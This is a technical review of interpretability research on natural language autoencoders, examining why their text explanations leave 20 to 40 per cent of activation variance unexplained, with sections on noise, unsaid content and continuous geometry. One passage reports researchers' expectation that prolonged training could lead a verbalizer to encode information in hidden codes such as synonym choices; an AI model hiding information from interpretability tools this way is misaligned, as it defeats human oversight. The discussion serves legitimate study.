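If models correct errors, small changes to an activation should have little effect on later layers until the changes pass some threshold. Heimersheim and Mendel found such activation plateaus in GPT-2. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes regions where small changes barely affect the output, except at the borders, where the output is highly sensitive. The regions emerge during training and become more distinct as training continues and in larger models. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) repeated the basic experiment on a model without layer normalisation, the step that rescales each layer's input. They got almost identical curves, so the plateaus are not simply a by-product of that step.

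Insensitivity alone would not show that a model distinguishes features from noise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore tested whether plateaus are wider for mixtures of features than for single features, as error correction in superposition should make them. They took activations from layer 2, rotated each one toward a chosen direction without changing its length, and recorded the angle at which the second-to-last layer's response crossed a threshold. They then did the same for mixtures of two directions. Let x and y be the parts of the change along the two directions, each divided by the amount that breaks the plateau on its own. The results fit the curve

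xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, only the overall size of the change matters, not its direction. If p is above 2, a mixture has to be larger than a pure change before the model reacts.

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between matched prompts ("He ran home", "She ran home") | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active SAE directions | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions found by searching for a large effect downstream | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
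| Difference between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Directions of highest variance | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for matched prompts held in six models. The row for highest variance shows that the directions that count most toward the FVE are no more privileged over their mixtures in the model than random directions are.

The privilege is modest, however. At the median p of 2.3 for matched prompts, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5 per cent larger than a pure change to have the same effect. If the same rule held for an even mixture of 100 such directions, the change would have to be about 35 per cent larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true values of p are probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's own. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and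 3.4 and fell toward 2 as they rotated the directions away from the features.

A change the size of the remainder is also not small in these experiments. In the earlier example, an FVE of 0.7 left an angle of about 22 degrees between the activation and its reconstruction. Rotating a layer-2 activation by 20 degrees toward the feminine end of a gender direction turned a story about a man thinking of moving to Austin into one about a girl with unusual earrings. The comparison is loose because the layers differ, but an error of that size is safe only if it points away from the features the model is using.

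*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) fits the noise view better. The researchers passed circles of equal-length activations through blocks of layers in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and measured where the layers squeezed neighbouring points together. Natural activations lay in basins where this happened, usually with a barrier between any two. English, Chinese and Greek text lay in separate basins, as did refusals and compliant answers. Moving a single token's activation into the refusal basin made Llama refuse to explain why the sky is blue. The basins also helped the researchers choose how far to move an activation. Moving each English activation to the low point of the neighbouring basin, instead of moving all of them by one tuned distance, lowered the rate of non-Chinese output on a new kind of text from 8.2 to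 6.6 per cent.

If later layers mostly respond to which basin an activation is in, its exact position inside the basin is noise, and a text only needs to convey the basin. That would explain how a few hundred tokens could describe thousands of numbers well enough. Finlayson and colleagues expect very similar activations, such as those of one token in slightly different contexts, to be more complicated, and those are the cases where fine detail would matter.

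Their comparison with artificial activations fits the view less well. They drew random vectors with the same mean and covariance as natural activations and passed them through the same layers. These vectors mostly shared one basin, without barriers between them, and at many layers they shrank where natural activations grew. At the best layer, growth alone separated natural from artificial vectors almost perfectly in all three model families. Matching the mean and covariance is evidently not enough to make the model treat a vector as natural. Combining known features isn't enough either. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) built activations out of SAE directions and found no plateaus around them like those around real ones. Either the combinations were wrong, or real activations contain something that the SAE's directions lack.

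The argument does not require superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim concede that plateaus might reflect some other learned robustness, or a mechanism that returns stray activations to a lower-dimensional surface where natural ones lie. The noise view depends more on the model's tolerance of changes to its activations than on the cause of that tolerance. The more serious gap is that these researchers chose which changes to make, whereas an NLA's remainder is whatever its text leaves out, which may not resemble a random direction.

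### The dispute over superposition

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped to establish superposition, rejected much of the evidence for it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that networks rarely pack unrelated concepts together. The argument concerns neurons, the individual units inside a layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the model was storing the car feature across those neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. The late layers of the same model had looked too mixed to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the model's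 architecture, with its size and training data unchanged.

On this account, apparent packing is mostly "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and develops related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job, 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out more generally that researchers use several different tests for whether a unit has a single meaning, and a unit can pass one and fail another.

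Other work supports the view that neurons are cleaner than researchers had assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined neurons' outputs and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

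If all this is right, interference inside the MLPs is probably too weak to supply much of the remainder, but the residual stream, which NLAs read, may have more interference. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, since a neuron can have several meanings without any superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about the neurons, partly because interference there would be too great, but still expects something like superposition in the stream, where the need for compression is much greater.

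The number of neurons a model needs on each token gives a sense of that need. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stop its loss, the error in its next-token predictions, from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These neurons all write into one vector of several thousand numbers, which has too few dimensions for all their directions to be at right angles. Even perfectly clean neurons would therefore overlap there, although many of them may be writing the same few things.

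*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Cammarata's colleagues, also gives the noise view some support. It describes an experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many expert blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in those blocks raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most of this weak activity therefore has little effect on the model's predictions, but each weak neuron still adds a little to the residual stream. Thousands of these contributions would add up to variation that the model hardly uses, even without superposition. It is unknown how much of an activation's variance this accounts for, and the small rise in loss suggests that the model makes some use of it.

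### What the noise view predicts

If the remainder is noise, splicing in the reconstruction should barely change the model's output, whether at the next token or much later. Swapping the remainders of two unrelated activations should have just as little effect, as long as the resulting activations resemble those that later layers normally receive. As NLAs improve, further gains in FVE should also eventually stop bringing the spliced model's output closer to the original and stop helping readers predict what the model will do.

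Structure in the remainder would not refute the view. Interference is a fixed function of the active features, so a probe might recover a topic or a name from it even though no part of the model ever does. The same applies to structure in SAE errors. Evidence that the model uses the remainder would count directly against the view, and some exists for SAEs. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that splicing in a leading SAE usually reduces a model's next-token prediction to the level expected from a tenth or even a hundredth of its training compute. A defender of the noise view could answer that a small part of the remainder causes all of this loss. If so, restoring a few directions that hold very little of the variance should repair the output, and restoring all the others should do almost nothing.

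## The view that the remainder could be said but was not

Even if the model depends on the remainder, English may still be able to express it. On this view, the verbalizer had too little space to write the missing content or too little reward for doing so, or the reconstructor made poor use of the verbalizer's text.

### How much a text can carry

Information theory measures how much a text t reveals about an activation h by their mutual information:

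I(h;t) = H(t) − H(t|h)

H(t) is the entropy of the texts, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify which text the verbalizer wrote. H(t|h) is the average number still needed by someone who already knows the activation. If the verbalizer always wrote the same text for the same activation, H(t|h) would be zero, and all the variety in the texts would reflect differences between activations. But the verbalizer samples its words at random. If it is equally likely to write "film" or "movie" whatever the activation, that choice accounts for one bit of H(t) but gives the reconstructor no information about the activation.

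The penalty for moving away from the warm start helps preserve this waste. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote the same text for some activation, and the warm-start verbalizer would have written that text with probability p. The penalty would then be proportional to log(1/p), which is large for any text longer than a few words.

*StateBridge* (2026), which describes a method for passing hidden states between language models, gives an upper limit on H(t). A sequence of K tokens from a vocabulary of V can carry at most K log₂ V bits, or about 1,100 bits for 64 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000. Readable English carries far less, because most sequences of tokens are not English. For example, if a 200-token text had 3 bits of entropy per token, and random wording accounted for one of those bits, the text would carry 400 bits about the activation.

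The next question is how good a copy 400 bits can buy. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) uses the standard tool for such questions, the rate-distortion function, which gives the lowest average reconstruction error possible when a code carries at most R bits. It has a simple form for an idealised source that varies along n independent dimensions with equal variance, each following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In the best case, each bit spent on a dimension halves the typical error along it, which divides the squared error by four. With R/n bits for each dimension, the best possible score is

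FVE = 1 − 2^(−2R/n)

For 500 dimensions, 400 bits give an FVE of 0.67 and 800 bits give 0.89. Doubling the length of the text would therefore remove two-thirds of the unexplained variance.

These numbers are only an illustration, since both the 500 dimensions and the 3 bits per token are assumptions. Real activations may allow a higher FVE for the same number of bits, because a Gaussian is the hardest source of a given variance to compress under squared error. Unequal variances would also raise the FVE. If 100 of the 500 dimensions held 80 per cent of the variance, the best code would assign more bits to those dimensions, and 400 bits would give an FVE of 0.86.

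Real activations seem easier to compress than the formula implies. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the input, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. Twelve tokens carry at most 206 bits, and the formula with 500 dimensions gives an FVE of only 0.44 for that many bits. The reconstructor does better because it starts as a copy of the model, so it already computes much of what the model computes from those tokens.

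Capacity alone therefore doesn't explain why NLAs leave 20 to 40 per cent of the variance unexplained. Text length doesn't seem to be the tightest limit at present either. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small penalty per token during training made the verbalizer's texts 28 per cent shorter without lowering the FVE. Doubling the penalty made them about 40 per cent shorter and lowered the FVE by only 0.015. These runs lasted just 250 steps, however, and a verbalizer trained for longer might use the extra length.

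### Useful content that training removes

Bazzani and Mossing's training curves are more direct evidence that verbalizers leave out things they could write. They tested NLAs on several tasks over 500 steps of joint training and averaged the results over 12 runs, which covered four designs with three random seeds each. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 steps, but after that they went in different directions:

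| Task for someone reading the NLA's text | Score after step 100 |
|---|---|
| Guess a secret word that the model is concealing | Keeps rising for most of training |
| Name a concept that the researchers injected into the activations | Keeps rising for most of training |
| Tell whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Roughly flat |
| Guess a blogger's age group | Roughly flat |
| Name a plausible method behind the model's answer to a maths problem | Falls |
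| Guess the era of a prose passage written between 1700 and 1920 | Falls |

The last two scores fell while the reconstructions were still improving. A limit of language is unlikely to explain the drop, because the same verbalizer had been producing more useful words a few hundred steps earlier. English could therefore express the content, and the verbalizer could get it from the activation.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information contributes too little to the reconstruction to be worth including. Suppose, for example, that a fact shifts the activation by +a or −a along one direction, with equal probability. Stating the fact takes one bit and lowers the squared error by a². If a is small, the verbalizer can reduce the error more by using its words for other details, even if the model's answer depends entirely on that fact. With further training, it gets better at finding those details,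 and its text no longer includes the method for solving the problem.

The scores that kept rising suggest instead that the reward favours the information but the verbalizer has not finished learning to report it, so more training of the same kind should help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the other scores stayed flat because the activation may not contain the information. Even Claude Opus 4.8 is much worse at inferring a blogger's age from the text itself than at inferring a passage's era. The hint task is to say what the model would have answered without the hint, and a single activation may hold little about that.

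Denamganaï gives a formal reason to take this possibility seriously. The verbalizer receives only the activation, so its text can't carry more information about anything than the activation does. But the model's next layer also draws on earlier tokens, so what decides the model's answer may be in those tokens rather than in the activation.

But Denamganaï's own experiment with hints, on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, suggests otherwise. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the model's answer, while the NLA texts never mentioned the hint. The two results don't contradict each other, because Bazzani and Mossing used different prompts and models. Denamganaï's result looks like a case of unsaid content, since "the hint caused this answer" is easy to write in English. However, a successful probe doesn't prove that later layers use the same signal.

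### Changing the reward

If verbalizers omit content because including it adds too little reward, a different reward should make them include some of it. Zhao, He and colleagues tested this in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), using a related method that has no reconstructor. They trained a decoder to recover a passage of at most 64 tokens from a single activation. They sampled several attempts for each activation and trained the decoder to prefer the better ones. An attempt scored well if another model could use it to answer questions about the passage's gist and details, and if it kept the right names and numbers.

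With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the average question-answering score rose from 0.46 after ordinary supervised training to 0.61 after four rounds of preference training. With the smaller Qwen3-4B as the decoder, it rose from 0.39 to 0.62. The activations always came from the same layer of the same frozen model, so the supervised decoders had probably left out a good deal of what the activations contained. The true gain may be smaller, because the model that supplied the rewards also graded the test. The share of highly repetitive outputs from the Llama decoder also rose from 0.6 to 28 per cent. The experiment had no reconstructor, so it can't show whether the recovered details would have been in an NLA's remainder.

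Bazzani and Mossing rewarded an NLA for true claims by having Claude Opus 4.8 check each text against the input and against several continuations that the model might have written. Using this reward throughout training reduced the number of false claims, but mainly by making the texts vague. For a notice about an event run by a Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA named the wrong universities, while the NLA trained with the truth reward mentioned only some academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation".

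Using the reward for only the last 50 steps of training worked better. The claims became substantially more accurate, and a judge's vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. Of the other abilities tested, only naming injected concepts clearly got worse.

A simpler scheme, tried on Qwen3.6-27B, rewards the verbalizer for names and numbers that occur in the input. Over 800 steps, the share of these details that were correct rose from 12 to 42 per cent, but the FVE rose only from 0.413 to 0.419. So the text can become much more accurate without noticeably shrinking the remainder.

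Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a more basic gap in the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The text "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is zero, just like the average of all four directions. The reconstructor's best single guess is no closer than before, so the verbalizer earns nothing for having written something true and informative. More generally, if activations and reconstructions both have length 1, the lowest expected squared error for a text t is

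2 − 2‖m(t)‖

where m(t) is, as before, the average of the activations that could have produced the text. Information that leaves this average unchanged earns no reward.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text, and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly north-east, "east or west" rules out north and leaves east as the likely answer. The verbalizer earns reward for texts that make this task easier at many levels of noise. Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with their own reruns of the standard method:

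| Target model | Classification accuracy, standard | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA | Unsupported or false claims, standard | Unsupported or false claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Classification accuracy measures how well a judge who reads only the NLA's text can identify properties of the input, such as its topic or tense. Accuracy barely changed with Flow-NLA, which suggests that the method mostly reduced made-up content and added little new content, at least of the kind these tests cover. The standard reward does have a gap, but there is little evidence so far that it keeps a large amount of information out of the text.

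### Errors that belong to the reconstructor

Some of the remainder has nothing to do with what the text leaves out. In one experiment, models had to answer about 900 competition mathematics problems for school students without writing out any working, and NLAs described the activation just before the answer. On average, reconstructions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B were further from the activations than a single fixed vector that pointed in the average direction of the activations on these problems.

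This baseline is harder to beat than the one in the FVE. The usual μ averages over all kinds of text, while the fixed vector here already captures everything the mathematics prompts have in common. An NLA can therefore have a respectable FVE on ordinary text and still do worse than this vector on the mathematics prompts.

Much of the error turned out to be the same for every problem. Let h̄ be the average activation over the problems and r̄ the average reconstruction. Then

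E‖h − r‖² = ‖h̄ − r̄‖² + E‖(h − h̄) − (r − r̄)‖²

The term ‖h̄ − r̄‖² comes from a constant offset, and the rest of the error comes from failing to track how the problems differ. To remove the offset, the researchers added h̄ − r̄ to every reconstruction and rescaled the result to length 1. On the 123 easiest problems, more than three-quarters of the corrected reconstructions beat the constant. Before the correction, the reconstructions beat it on only 10 of the 39 problems that Qwen had solved. Estimating the offset from half of the problems worked about as well, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the correction to the test problems.

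The correction didn't change the texts. In the earlier split of the error, the offset belongs to the part that the reconstructor adds, and a reconstructor trained on such prompts could presumably learn to remove it. The prompts were unusual, with ten worked examples and each problem stated five times, so the NLA's training data probably contained little like them.

Even after the correction, the reconstructions don't capture much detail. When the researchers varied only the key number in a problem, the Qwen reconstructions showed almost no sign of the change. A number is easy to put into words, so the verbalizer may have failed to report something it could have said. But this small model can't solve most of the problems, and it may no longer have held the number clearly at that layer and token.

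### Whether more training would bring more description

The most serious objection to this account is that the remainder could shrink without the text describing any more of the activation. The capacity formula counts every bit, whether or not a person can read it. Random choices between synonyms currently carry no information, so a private code could use them. For example, training could make "film" stand for one state and "movie" for another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough training would probably lead an NLA to use hidden codes, though they haven't seen this in their own runs.

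The other risk is that the verbalizer copies the input text. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA whose verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive tokens and whose reconstructor had to rebuild the last one. Its texts contained copied runs averaging 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. Its FVE was about 0.8, but their reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens had reached 0.64, so copying could account for much of that score. The NLA still did about as well as the ordinary one on most of their tests and was better at guessing a passage's era, so they don't consider copying a major problem yet. However, longer texts would leave more room for it.

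In practice, training brings out content that the warm start left unsaid, but it also produces a growing number of inventions. In all three of their standard reruns, Lek and colleagues found that the texts became less reliable as the FVE rose. An index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. But the texts also became more specific. Lek and colleagues used pairs of similar sentences, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and measured how much more probability a judge gave to the correct answer when it saw the right sentence's NLA text instead of its partner's. In the first few hundred updates, this advantage rose from 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats, so the typical ratio of the two probabilities rose from about 2–3 to about 3–11.

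### What the account predicts

If the remainder is mostly unsaid content and reconstructor error, it should shrink with longer texts, more training and better reconstructors. The gains should persist when the text is paraphrased and copied passages are removed, and people who read only the text should be able to answer more questions about what the model is doing. If several independently trained reconstructors instead levelled off at about the same FVE, well below 1, despite ample text length and training, unsaid content would be a much less likely explanation for the rest.

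## The view that the remainder is continuous geometry that words carry badly

Longer texts and better training might help least with quantities that vary smoothly. An NLA's text can describe a line of print as nearly full, while the model represents an estimate of how many characters the line contains. On this view, much of the remainder consists of such exact values. The reconstructor can recover a quantity's approximate value from the text, but the difference between that and the exact value is lost.

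### Storing a quantity as a position

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains why storing a number as a distance along one direction, the way an SAE represents a feature, works badly over a wide range. Suppose a model must tell 150 values apart, and neighbouring values need a gap of δ to stay distinct despite noise. On a straight line, the last value is 149δ from the first, so activations for large values would have to be far longer than those for small ones. Layer normalisation then brings them all to similar lengths, which squeezes the values together again. Giving every value its own direction at right angles to the rest would avoid this but use 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring values apart while the activations stay about the same length.

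A curve also makes comparison easier, because an attention head can rotate one curve until it lines up with another and so detect when two quantities nearly match. If the values lay on a single line, a linear operation could only stretch or shift them.

Two numbers stored side by side, such as latitude and longitude, are two separate one-dimensional features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A circle passes this test because a point's horizontal coordinate limits its vertical coordinate to at most two values.

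Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the idea to a whole activation:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Each mᵢ is a position on some curve or surface, fᵢ maps that position into activation space, and only a few of the many possible terms are present at once. If every curve is a straight ray, the formula reduces to an SAE's sum of directions. Bhalla and colleagues use the formula as a model to reason with and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

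### Days, numbers, characters and beliefs

The best-known example is how models represent the calendar. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE directions that point in similar ways and looked at what each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, they found groups in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lie in order around a circle. Mistral 7B has circles for days and months. To test whether models use these circles, the researchers asked two models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the point for one day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything else in that activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the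 whole activation from a prompt about the other day.

Numbers have a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation for a whole number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a fitted matrix. The first entry is a straight line, and each period T adds a circle. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, for example, and the one with period 2 tracks whether the number is even. A line combined with a circle gives a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix. To test it on addition in GPT-J, they ran a prompt with the wrong number in it, inserted an activation for the right number, and measured how much the raw score of the right answer rose. The true activation raised it by 8.34, the fitted helix by 7.21, and the nine directions of highest variance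 by 6.13. The helix did worse than those nine directions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the representation of numbers probably has further structure.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku prose with line breaks at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model sees only tokens, but to predict the next break it has to track how many characters the current line contains, a quantity few readers would think to ask about. The researchers averaged the activations at each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95 per cent of their variance. Replacing the average for one count with that for another changed whether the model broke the line, and deleting the curve's subspace seriously damaged the model's predictions only where a line break came next. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 even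 though the averages form a curve, so a successful linear probe doesn't show that a quantity is represented along a straight line.

Probabilities can be geometric too. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on symbols from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer who sees only the symbols can assign a probability to each state. The three probabilities add up to 1, so they correspond to a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule, and the reachable points form a fractal. A linear regression found a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream where the activations reproduce this fractal. The pattern collapsed when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence.

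In another process, many different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the model's representations, taken across all its layers, matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The model therefore keeps graded information that its next output doesn't need. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found fractals of a markedly different shape partway through such networks. A verbalizer that reads an intermediate layer might therefore have to describe a belief that the model has only partly computed.

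Like these toy transformers, large models have smooth shapes in their activations. Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements for age, temperature and colour in Llama-3.1-8B. Gradually moving an activation between the average activations for two values changed the model's output smoothly, for instance when it described a temperature in words.

### What a coarse name loses

A simple calculation shows how much variance a name can capture. Let a point be equally likely to lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1, so that its variance is 1. The text gives one of m labels, each of which covers an arc of the same length. The best guess from a label is the average of its arc, which lies inside the circle at a distance from the centre of

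(m/2π) ∫ cos φ dφ = sin(π/m) / (π/m)

where φ runs from −π/m to π/m. The variance explained is the square of this distance. If D is the distortion, meaning the mean squared error as a share of the variance, then

1 − D = (sin(π/m) / (π/m))²

| Number of labels | Bits needed | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 41% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 68% |
| 7 | 2.8 | 93% |
| 12 | 3.6 | 98% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 99.97% |

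The labels leave out real content. With seven labels, two points can be up to 51 degrees apart and still get the same name. If the model's answer depends on which of the two points the activation encodes, the text omits the fact that determines the answer, even though it explains 93 per cent of the circle's variance. Training barely rewards the verbalizer for being more precise. If the circle accounts for 1 per cent of an activation's variance, going from seven labels to twelve raises the FVE by about 0.0004.

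By the same arithmetic, coarse naming of one quantity can't explain a gap of 30 per cent. Even if an activation were only a sum of independent circles, seven labels for each would give an FVE of 0.93. An FVE of about 0.7 would require the text to use only three labels per circle, or to use seven labels for the circles that carry three-quarters of the variance and omit the rest. In the second case, the additional loss would come from unsaid content rather than geometry. Three labels per circle is conceivable if there are many circles, since labelling 250 of them would use almost all of the 400 bits in the earlier capacity example.

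Nobody knows how many such quantities an activation holds. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2's SAE directions by how irreducible they seemed, and their three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th. They didn't know why they hadn't found more interpretable groups. Perhaps few exist, or most have more than two dimensions or don't match any idea the researchers recognised.

Curvature alone need not leave a large remainder. Ten dictionary features, each active along one stretch of the curve, reconstruct Gurnee and colleagues' 150 average activations closely, with only slight kinks. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues studied explained more than 85 per cent of the variance and preserved the curves, but spread each one over many overlapping features. Still, *How to track your tangent space* (2026) credits Zaher and colleagues with showing that an SAE's reconstruction quality depends partly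 on curvature.

A name loses more information when the curve twists. On the number helix, "a number in the forties" preserves 97 per cent of the variance of the circle with period 100, but none of the variance of the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, because each of those completes a whole number of turns over ten consecutive numbers. If the four circles were equally large, the phrase would explain only about a quarter of their combined variance. The circles with longer periods are larger, so the actual share is higher.

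Wrong labels can reduce the variance explained more than coarse labels do. Suppose the text uses seven labels but picks a wrong one at random in a tenth of cases. The best guess from each label moves towards the centre of the circle, and the variance explained falls from 93 to 73 per cent. NLAs often get details wrong, so misreading a quantity may account for more of the remainder than rounding it does.

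### Whether positions between the names mean anything

The calculation assumes that the model uses the whole circle. Engels and colleagues acknowledged that the days mostly sit at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. But they found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly to the Sunday side of Monday, and "very late on Monday" slightly to the Tuesday side, and took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time.

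Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested that reading in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They moved a weekday's activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The model's behaviour hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states. Adding a clock time to a sentence shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but not along the circle.

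If only seven positions occur, seven names are enough to specify them exactly. Even if every point lay the full 6.3 degrees from its day's average, naming the day would leave only about 1 per cent of the circle's variance unexplained, compared with 7 per cent in the calculation.

The result is less tidy in ordinary web text, where points for the same day scatter around their average by 0.65 of the circle's radius. Knowing the day would therefore leave roughly 30 per cent of the variance in that plane unexplained (0.65² = 0.42, compared with about 1 for the differences between days). But most of this scatter comes from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shared shift, the scatter fell to 0.23. So even in the plane of the best-known circle, naming the day correctly can leave a large remainder that has little to do with exact position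 around the circle.

Weekdays are a hard case for the continuous view, because the concept has only seven values. Gupta and colleagues leave colour and other smoothly varying concepts for later work, and warn that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model normally uses. Even their weekdays involve a graded quantity. When a prompt was evenly divided between two days, the point moved 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre, so its distance from the centre reflects how strongly the prompt favours one day. The character count is a better candidate for a continuous representation. Probes after layer 1 miss the count by about five characters, so neighbouring counts are hard to distinguish.

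A curved shape can also carry a discrete value. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using 28 neurons that also handle ordinary addition, and later layers convert 14 to February. It has a circle for the months but doesn't find the answer by moving around it. Copying the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition prompt tended to make the model output 14. The sum lies on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, yet the word "fourteen" expresses it completely. These findings are compatible with the earlier experiment on days, which changed the circle at the token that names the day, not where the model computes the sum.

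Much of the evidence for smooth shapes also comes from averages. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) cautions that averages can lie along a line even if individual activations don't cluster near it. The 95 per cent for character counts is a share of the variance among averages. It doesn't measure how much of the variance among individual activations the curve accounts for, which is what matters for the remainder.

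*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides the activation space of two models into up to 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions of variation around it. The centre is a little like a name, which leaves open an activation's offset, its position relative to the centre. In Gemma-2-2B, the centres alone were enough to locate and change the model's representation of a place's continent, country or language. But for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80 to 39 per cent without the offsets.

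Position within a region can therefore carry information the model uses. Here, that information is easy to state as "the answer is the second option". Other offsets had simple descriptions too. In a region about genres, separate directions favoured fantasy, television series and detective stories. A text that named only the region would omit these details, but a slightly longer one could include them.

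### What numerals can and cannot do

Numerals can express a continuous value to any precision, even though language is discrete. If a numeral picks out one of m equally spaced points on a circle, the distortion is about π²/(3m²) when m is large, so each extra decimal digit divides the unexplained variance by 100. Three digits leave about three parts in a million. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that every whole number up to 999 is a single token in Llama-3.1-8B, so one token could place a point on a circle with an error far too small to show up in the FVE. The model's estimate may also be rough, and a count accurate only to within five characters needs no decimals.

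Length remains a limit. If naming a quantity and giving its value takes five tokens, a 200-token text has room for about 40 quantities. An activation that held hundreds of quantities, all in use, would contain unverbalizable content in the sense defined earlier, although each value would be easy to state on its own.

The verbalizer may also be unable to read the value. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to trust an NLA's themes more than its details, and in the mathematics experiment described earlier, changing the key number in a problem barely changed the reconstructions. In one encouraging case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491, and the NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked it out in advance. A separate method found that internal features for "ends with 91" were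 active while the model read the problem. However, a number that the model is about to write may be much easier to verbalize than a count it never mentions, and Claude's warm-start summaries probably never mention such counts.

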